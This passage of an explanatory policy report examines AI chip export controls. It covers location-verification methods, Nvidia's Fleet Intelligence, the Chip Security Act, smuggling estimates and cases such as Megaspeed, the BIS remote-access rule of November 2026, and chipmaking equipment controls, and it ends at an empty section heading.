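The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most detailed comparison of methods in September 2026. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers who made the comparison. The researchers judged five groups of methods by whether the results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The researchers viewed mail-in inspections less favourably than Avellar and Grunewald did because they considered this method insufficiently secure.

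The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is plausible because an inspector's second visit costs about as much as the first, while a server can repeat its check for almost nothing.

Simulating ten million combinations of the same assumptions doesn't correct a wrong assumption, such as a mistaken estimate of how often smugglers would evade the check. The result compares the two methods on value for money, not on the share of smuggled chips each would find. Feldgoise said timed signals had serious limitations and recommended keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

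Estimates of the direct cost have risen but remain low. The IAPS paper estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar figure for the chip software alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. At a rough price of $30,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s. At a hypothetical $25,000 per inspection, it would pay for 500 inspections a year.

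### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a location check into Fleet Intelligence, software announced in December 2025 that customers install to monitor the condition and inventory of their chips. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025), the software uses attestation to identify the chips and measures communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country they are in. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have better attestation than older ones, and was still considering what to do about earlier generations such as the H100's.

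The software was optional at first, so a buyer who planned to resell chips in China had no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the requirement covers non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, and that the tool is free. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the information will be available for Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

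The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips the new requirement should cover, so outsiders cannot calculate the tool's share of that total. For comparison, BIS had approved almost nine times as many chips as the tool covers for China alone by May 2026.

The requirement addresses an obvious risk, because the neoclouds include companies like Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company under American investigation. It does not cover companies that buy servers for their own use, and a front company could claim to be one. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a customer that did not comply, which would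 be a serious threat during a shortage, but it would have to be willing to lose the sale.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn this kind of voluntary effort into a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has not yet become law.

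The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered AI chips that a company sends to a foreign country or transfers within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks of whether the chips had reached a forbidden destination. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Under this wording, the requirement would not cover chips already abroad unless someone transferred them to another owner or moved them to another country.

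The March text of the bill does not require timed signals, though supporters often describe it as a tracking law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Company declarations may also be enough, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore require anything from regular cryptographic checks to a signed form from exporters.

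Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a fair criticism of the definition, although the department could require surprise visits in its own rules. She also thinks the one-year deadline is too long. A shorter deadline would mostly favour methods that chipmakers can add in software, because new hardware takes years to design and produce.

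In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been much more positive in private. He said its representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

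Other evidence supports Foster on the narrow technical question, which matters because he wants the bill to pass and his recollection alone would be weak evidence. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia has a product for estimating which country a chip is in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* also cites two sources who said Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

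The association could still be right that the requirements are untested. Alphabet is tracking its own chips in its own data centres, so it has no reason to falsify the results. A national system would have to deal with uncooperative owners, several manufacturers and older chips. Nvidia's November announcement makes it hard to defend the claim that the requirements are "infeasible" for its newest products, but it doesn't show how reliable the checks would be against smugglers.

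### Chips that need a licence to run

Knowing that a chip is in China does not stop anyone from using it. In 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without proper authorisation. The Chip Security Act does not require this, but he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect.

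This licence is a small digital file, separate from the licence BIS issues to a seller. One way it could be used is as follows.

1. The owner asks the regulator, or a company acting for it, to renew the licence for a particular chip.
2. The regulator checks the owner's records and perhaps the chip's location, then signs a new licence with a secret key.
3. The chip uses the matching public key to confirm that the licence is genuine and meant for that chip.
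4. The chip runs until the licence expires. Without a new one it then shuts down or works more slowly.

The file can reach the chip on a storage device, so the chip need not be online. In a 2024 paper on this "offline licensing", James Petrie argued that a software update might be enough to add it to existing chips such as the H100, which appeared to have the necessary security features. He also warned that without hardware changes, people with physical access and expensive equipment could attack the system.

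If the licence lasts 30 days, a chip may keep working for up to 30 days after it is sold to a smuggler. A one-day licence would cut that to a day but require about 30 times as many renewals, each of which can go wrong. If a million chips renew once a month and the system wrongly refuses one renewal in 10,000, about 100 chips would stop working every month. With daily renewals and the same error rate, there would be about 3,000 such failures a month. When thousands of chips train a model together, one failure can interrupt the whole job until engineers replace the chip.

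Licensing would enforce the rules far more directly than a location check, but it would do more damage if the regulator made a mistake or lost control of its signing key. An attacker with that key might be able to license smuggled chips. A government could also stop renewing an ally's licences during a trade dispute. These risks are a good reason to try location checks first, because an error there leads to an inspection rather than a shutdown.

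### From where a chip is to what it does

A chip can stay in an approved building while its user changes. A neocloud in Malaysia might rent a cluster to a local university in March and to a Chinese AI developer in April, and the timed signal would be the same both months. Tech Policy Press made this objection to the Chip Security Act in 2025, arguing that a chip's location means little without knowing who controls the computing. This is a strong argument against relying on location alone, but location is still useful for detecting a chip that should be in Malaysia and is in China, which is a problem whoever uses it.

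BIS could begin by checking customers more thoroughly. Exporters could investigate who owns a company, check whether its stated purpose for the chips fits its business, and report warning signs. A small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of AI chips would attract attention, though a well-funded front company could invent a business that needed them.

A cloud company's records can also show how much computing a customer used. Avellar and Grunewald propose an audit based on

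Operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used × seconds of use × number of chips

For 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent of their peak, this gives

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a twentieth of the computing that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A customer could stay below a limit at each of several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information. The audit also can't show what the operations were for, because a total doesn't distinguish a chatbot from the commercial recommender systems that BIS exempted in November 2026. Some dangerous uses, such as work on biological weapons, may need too little computing to stand out.

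*Workload attestation* would provide evidence of what the chips computed. Chips can already sign a statement about the software that controls them, which cloud customers use to check that nobody has tampered with their machines. Proving what happened during weeks of training on thousands of chips is much harder. In a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the chips would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give an inspector the training data, the program and the saved weights. The inspector would rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

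A rerun may not match the original training exactly, even if the developer reported it honestly, because chips can round numbers differently when they perform the same calculations in a different order. The inspector would therefore need to accept small differences without accepting a false account of the training. The developer would also want the rerun done in a facility both sides trusted, since the weights may be worth billions of dollars. Records from declared chips would not reveal training on chips the inspector did not know about.

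Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would go further and enforce rules while the chip is running. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor its work. Two governments might agree, for example, to ban training models above a certain size without safety tests. The guarantee processor could confirm that a training run complied, or stop it, without showing either government the data or the model.

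"Flexible" means that the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware. This is useful because a limit that makes sense in 2027 may be obsolete by 2030, but it also makes control over updates critical. If one government could change the rules alone, it could switch off chips the other had bought. The 2025 proposal calls for publishing the system's software and designs so that both governments could examine them. They would still have to check that the factory had followed the published designs.

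None of this is ready to support an international agreement. Petrie and his colleagues presented FlexHEG as a technically difficult proposal. A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommended combining six approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers, but warned that developers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. Avellar and Grunewald wanted methods that BIS could use within about a year, so their proposals rely mostly on records, inspections and existing chip features.

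The same technology must also meet different requirements under export controls and international agreements. The United States can require foreign buyers to accept American servers as a condition of sale. In an agreement between equals, China would have little reason to trust those servers, and it could use Huawei's chips, which have no connection to Nvidia's system. For such an agreement, independent monitoring devices may be more useful than features an American company builds into its own products.

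### Back doors, privacy and foreign trust

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that the meeting also covered American plans for location tracking. Nvidia denied the accusation and has since campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

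The Chinese authorities published no evidence of a back door in the H20. They also had an economic reason to discourage its use, since they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But they had some grounds for suspicion. A few months earlier, Foster had publicly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and a foreign government could reasonably wonder what Congress would demand next.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it does not involve such controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a set area. This would keep the Commerce Department from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop Nvidia from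 adding one or Congress from requiring one in another law.

Security holes are a more practical concern. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the act would give attackers new opportunities. Any software that communicates with outside servers can contain mistakes, and the same mistake could affect many data centres at once. In October, for example, Lava found that a different Nvidia monitoring tool, which some operators had left open to the public, had a serious flaw that let strangers crash it. Nvidia has since corrected the flaw.

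A location check doesn't have to expose much, because it needs only a random number, a signature and a time, and it can run separately from the customer's data and models. Software experts told Reuters that location checks were possible without weakening a chip's security, according to The Decoder. Nvidia or an independent laboratory would still have to test the finished system to confirm this.

This distinction also matters for privacy. A monthly signal confirming that a chip is outside China reveals little beyond its approximate location. Fleet Intelligence collects data on the condition and inventory of a whole group of chips, which could help a competitor or an intelligence service estimate a company's plans. If the law required only the location signal, a customer could protect this data by refusing the rest of the software, but Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds covers both.

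Customers may object even to a secure and narrow check. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like a tool of the US government, though it accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips themselves. Some buyers could then prefer Chinese products or pay to develop their own. For now, few buyers can get equally good chips elsewhere in large numbers, so the loss of trust will probably not reduce Nvidia's sales. It could matter a great deal later if Huawei or another supplier had enough chips to export.

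The US government could reduce the damage by letting an independent organisation run some of the servers, publishing the software for inspection and limiting how long anyone keeps the data. These measures would reassure a cloud company in Malaysia more than the Chinese government, which objects to the controls themselves. Foster's licensing plan would make even the Malaysian company harder to reassure, because its business would depend on an American decision each time a licence came up for renewal.

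## How many controlled chips reach Chinese users anyway?

Smugglers had probably taken several hundred thousand AI chips into China by the end of 2025, though courts have confirmed only a small fraction of that. Chinese companies have also used controlled chips outside China, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or renting time on them in foreign data centres. BIS says selling to those subsidiaries has required a licence since 2023. The law on renting was unclear until the rule of 19 November 2026, though many lawyers thought renting was legal.

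### Estimates of smuggling

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed from limited information about smuggling that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year, mostly through independent entrepreneurs (CNAS, 2023). It expected larger and better organised operations to follow as AI became more important to the Chinese state and armed forces.

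CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips entered China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model, which calculates a range of totals from the plausible values of each uncertain input.

CNAS (2025) based its estimate partly on 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who disclosed their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips if they sold servers and 400 if they sold separate cards. CNAS calculated that the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The figure is too high if several resellers advertised the same chips or claimed stock they only hoped to obtain. It could also be too low, because the search left out private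 deals and chips that had already sold.

The most recent large estimate is a cumulative total to the end of 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, gives a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. Measured by TPP, a B200 would count as about 2.3.

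| Estimate | Period | Range | Median | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds, plausibly low thousands | None given | Authors' judgement |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 140,000 | Press reports, online listings |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 | Indictments, investigative reports, resale market |

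Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reports and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of the computing power China obtained legally or made itself, so this legal and domestic supply must have been around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If smuggling added 660,000 to that supply, it would account for about 35 per cent of China's total. The share would be 19 per cent at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57 per cent at the high end.

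The low end of the range is close to the total of the reported cases, most of which have not been tested in court. If several of the larger allegations are wrong, the true figure could be below 290,000. The later estimate isn't an independent check on the earlier one, because Epoch AI's analysis of the resale market reuses work by CNAS.

Trade statistics provide some separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a seller breaking American export law has a reason to hide the shipment, but the Chinese buyer doesn't have the same reason to hide it from Chinese customs. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s.

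The pattern could also have innocent explanations, since countries often disagree about the origin or destination of goods that pass through a third port, and many servers contain no AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

Nvidia has long played the problem down. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That was too strong even then, given the evidence CNAS had collected, and a Texas company later admitted that it had smuggled Nvidia chips that spring. The claim that little smuggling has been proven is easier to defend, but the proven amount is a poor guide to the total because it includes only cases that investigators have found and courts have decided.

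### The $160 million case and the Supermicro indictment

The Justice Department unsealed the Texas case on 8 December 2025. Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court records, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The total includes attempts, so some of those chips never arrived. Prosecutors also announced charges against two other men, but the company's plea did not establish their guilt.

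The Supermicro case is much larger, but its allegations were unproven when prosecutors announced them. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders. They did not charge the company. The indictment alleges that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

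The $2.5 billion figure that leads many accounts of the case is the value of everything the company bought. The $510 million would buy at most 17,000 chips at the same rough price, and fewer once the rest of each server is included. Even if prosecutors prove everything, the two cases together would account for only a small part of the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count.

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) cites their joint statement, in which they also gave a timeline of their Megaspeed investigation and said they wanted to correct inaccurate public reports about it.

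### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the joint statement announced no charges.

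BIS put Megaspeed and six connected companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the reason as "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Such a risk is enough for a listing, so the listing doesn't show that any of the companies diverted chips. They now need a licence for anything subject to American export rules, which BIS will refuse by default.

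One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. In 2024 it lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its whole business as security. Corporate filings cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) show that Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. The loan gave Alibaba a financial interest in the business, but it isn't evidence that any chips went to China. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips and plans to challenge the listing, and Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

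If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies used them over a network, Megaspeed may have been offering a service that BIS had not clearly prohibited. Sending them to China without a licence would have been diversion.

The scope of the listing is also disputed. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacks the footnote BIS uses to extend a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever they were made. BIS seems to be right about AI chips, because its foreign direct product rule for them already applies worldwide, but the missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment.

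The case became a political scandal when Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not decided whether she was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

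### What BIS has to work with

BIS is a small agency. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. That money covers writing rules and reviewing licences as well as enforcement. It has had between 500 and 600 employees in recent years. In 2024 it had one export control officer, an official posted abroad to check buyers, for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Speedmatrix alone had assets worth about nine times the agency's 2026 budget.

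According to the joint statement, Commerce has raised its penalties across export control cases eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. This is weak evidence of better policing of AI chips, because a few large settlements can dominate the total. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments of chipmaking equipment.

More staff would help BIS check buyers, but staffing was not the only problem in the Megaspeed case. Seventeen months passed between the visit in June 2025 and the listing, though listing a company takes few staff once officials have the evidence. Commerce had listed nobody since October 2025, around the time the United States and China agreed a trade truce. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department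 then took over the investigation. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry.

### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can buy AI chips and use them there, so an estimate of chips smuggled into China would not include them. Since late 2023, the headquarters test has required a licence for such sales. In May 2026, American officials disagreed about whether the test was still in force.

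The confusion went back to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the licence requirement for some chips to a different part of the regulations, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, sellers began to ask whether it had also stopped enforcing that licence requirement. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo began circulating in Washington. It claimed that Chinese companies now faced no restrictions on buying the most advanced chips.

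Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance saying that sellers still needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. It said the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. According to Tech Times, Bloomberg then reported that some Trump administration officials privately thought the agency had opened a loophole by mistake.

The agency's account has some support in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), which told companies that the older controls remained, including those on foreign firms with Chinese parents. A careful seller could therefore have known the official position. But the text of the regulations was confusing enough that the government's own officials disagreed about it, and a company facing a penalty would surely point that out.

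Tech Times suggests the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but by its own dates only about 12 months passed between the decision in May 2025 and the guidance. It also gives no count of the chips that subsidiaries bought in that time, so the size of this route is unknown.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting appealed to Chinese companies because it seemed legal. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

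As BIS tightened its controls on shipments to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained models on Nvidia chips abroad. None of this gives a total for chips reaching Chinese users, since import figures include chips for local and American customers and customs records don't show who will use them.

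A rented chip is less useful to China than a smuggled one in some respects, because the provider can end the service and American officials can pressure the provider. But once a company has trained a model, it can keep the weights and run them in China even if the rental ends.

### The data-centre rule of 19 November 2026

BIS now requires a licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the stated concerns as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance.

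The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. National Law Review converts this into H100s, using a TPP of 15,832 for each:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies access to 757 H100s before its suppliers need a licence under this provision. For B200s, the threshold is 334 chips, or about five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this provision's threshold.

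That is still enough for serious work. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 757 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly a ninth of the estimated total used to train GPT-4. A leading developer needs far more chips, since the largest clusters have over 100,000.

BIS adds together the chips in *linked data centres*, which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. According to Morrison Foerster, a digital link is enough. Suppose an operator gives Chinese customers 500 H100s in Johor Bahru and 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the rule applies.

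Suppliers have to ask a data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a restricted use. Holland & Knight says indirect access also counts, for instance when a non-Chinese customer of the data centre trains models for a Chinese company.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand that requires a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to receive a licence, not just apply for one, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case but has not published its criteria, and Legal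 500 points out that the rule doesn't specify what happens if an application is still pending on the last day.

Data centres don't need a licence for computing that only runs commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must exist exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. According to WilmerHale, the exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so an online shop could use exempt chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, but not to write descriptions of them. The exemption covers a large, ordinary use of AI chips, but it depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running, which is hard to verify.

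National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in a data centre in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. American officials can investigate a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but this is still an odd gap in a rule meant to limit Chinese access to computing power.

### New licences for South-East Asia and Brazil

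The same rule introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies whatever the chips are for. Suppliers that use the exemption for buyers with American headquarters must report to BIS every month. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials, according to Greenberg Traurig. The commerce secretary can extend the requirement to other countries.

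Sources disagree about whether the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates is new. Holland & Knight describes it as new, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Legal 500 says the rule preserves the treatment the country received in July 2026, when BIS began to review most licences under a presumption of approval. The Emirates were already on the October 2023 list of countries subject to licence requirements, which Mondaq reproduces. The provision therefore seems to reword an existing requirement, probably because BIS reclassified the country in July.

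### Does existing law authorise the rule?

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce also cited the act to justify issuing the rule without asking for comments first.

BIS has a strong argument when someone ships a new chip. Export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product, and a supplier that knows its chips will serve Chinese AI developers is still exporting hardware. A change of use at an existing data centre is a harder case, but BIS still has a reasonable argument because its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user.

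BIS's position is weakest for services that had already started. A data centre that served a Chinese company in October and still does in December has exported nothing and changed neither the use nor the user. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift. BIS may not need to win that argument in practice, because it can threaten the data centre's future supply of chips.

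The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the purchaser or used more than half of the computing power remotely. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's guidance of May 2025. According to Mondaq, that guidance treated training AI models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If a licence was already required whenever a Chinese company was the main user, the guidance left out the most important point by warning only about those uses. BIS could reply that the guidance dealt with a separate prohibition, but a company that relied on it could fairly complain of being punished retroactively.

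WilmerHale's strongest evidence against BIS is that the agency had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control access to chips through cloud computing. The House passed the bill by a wide margin in January 2026, but it has not become law. When it backed the bill, BIS apparently thought it needed the new power, but that doesn't prove it lacked the power, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm authority they believe they have.

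A court may never settle the matter. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules, so a company would probably have to argue that the agency had exceeded its powers altogether or violated the constitution. Data-centre operators that need Nvidia's chips also have good reason not to sue the agency that licenses them.

Congress could remove much of the legal doubt. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. But the revised AI Overwatch Act that lawmakers circulated in November would ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, according to Lau and colleagues. If the final defence bill includes the remote access ban, BIS will have a clear legal basis for controlling access to those chips, though not necessarily to older ones such as the H100.

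## How do controls on chipmaking equipment work, and how far has China got without it?

Bans on selling chipmaking machines to China limit the chips it can make for itself. If Chinese factories could make enough good chips, Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle or rent Nvidia's. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the United States and Japan have since restricted many others. Chinese factories make AI chips with older machines, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

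Controlling equipment matters more in the long run than controlling chips, because an AI chip is out of date after about five years, while a lithography machine can make new chips for twenty. An equipment ban is also easier to enforce. ASML sells only a few hundred machines a year, and its own engineers install them, so smuggling one is much harder than smuggling a crate of chips. But the ban works slowly, because China keeps every machine it has already bought.

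### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

A lithography machine prints finer lines if its light has a shorter wavelength or its optics gather light from a wider angle. Engineers estimate the narrowest line it can print in one exposure as

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the angle, and *k* depends on the quality of the process and is about 0.28 in good mass production. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These *immersion* machines have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 40 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an aperture of only 0.33 the limit falls to about 11 nanometres.

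EUV light is hard to produce and steer. In ASML's machines, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, which leaves less than 3 per cent after ten mirrors.

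ASML needed about two decades and a lot of outside help to make EUV work in a factory. American national laboratories did much of the early research, in a programme funded by Intel and other chipmakers. ASML was allowed to join, but its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon were not. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML in 2012, and a year later ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that develops the light source. A competitor would have to reproduce the work of all these suppliers, and Nikon gave up after building prototypes. The American government has some control over EUV machines, although they are a Dutch product, because ASML can't build them without Cymer's parts from California.

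### How older machines reach 7 nm

The finest wires in TSMC's first 7 nm process are 40 nanometres apart, measured from the centre of one to the centre of the next. The lines are therefore about 20 nanometres wide, half of what an immersion machine can print at once. A factory without EUV gets round this by exposing the same layer more than once:

1. It prints lines 80 nanometres apart and etches them into a temporary layer.
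2. It coats the wafer again and prints a second set of lines, shifted by 40 nanometres, in the gaps.
3. It etches the combined pattern into the chip.

In another version, the factory deposits material along both sides of each line and then removes the original line, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice leaves four lines.

The method is known to work, because TSMC used it for 7 nm chips in 2018, before it had EUV machines in production. At 5 nm the finest wires are about 30 nanometres apart, so doubling the lines is no longer enough and the factory has to quadruple them.

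Making advanced chips without EUV takes more steps. ASML once estimated that the critical layers of a 7 nm chip take 34 lithography steps with immersion machines alone and nine with EUV. ASML had EUV machines to sell, but no one disputes that they reduce the number of steps. Each extra exposure also requires more coating, etching and measuring, and a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. If each of 25 extra steps spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, only 78 per cent would survive. The factory also needs more machines for the same output, since every wafer passes through them more often.

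### The Dutch, Japanese and American controls

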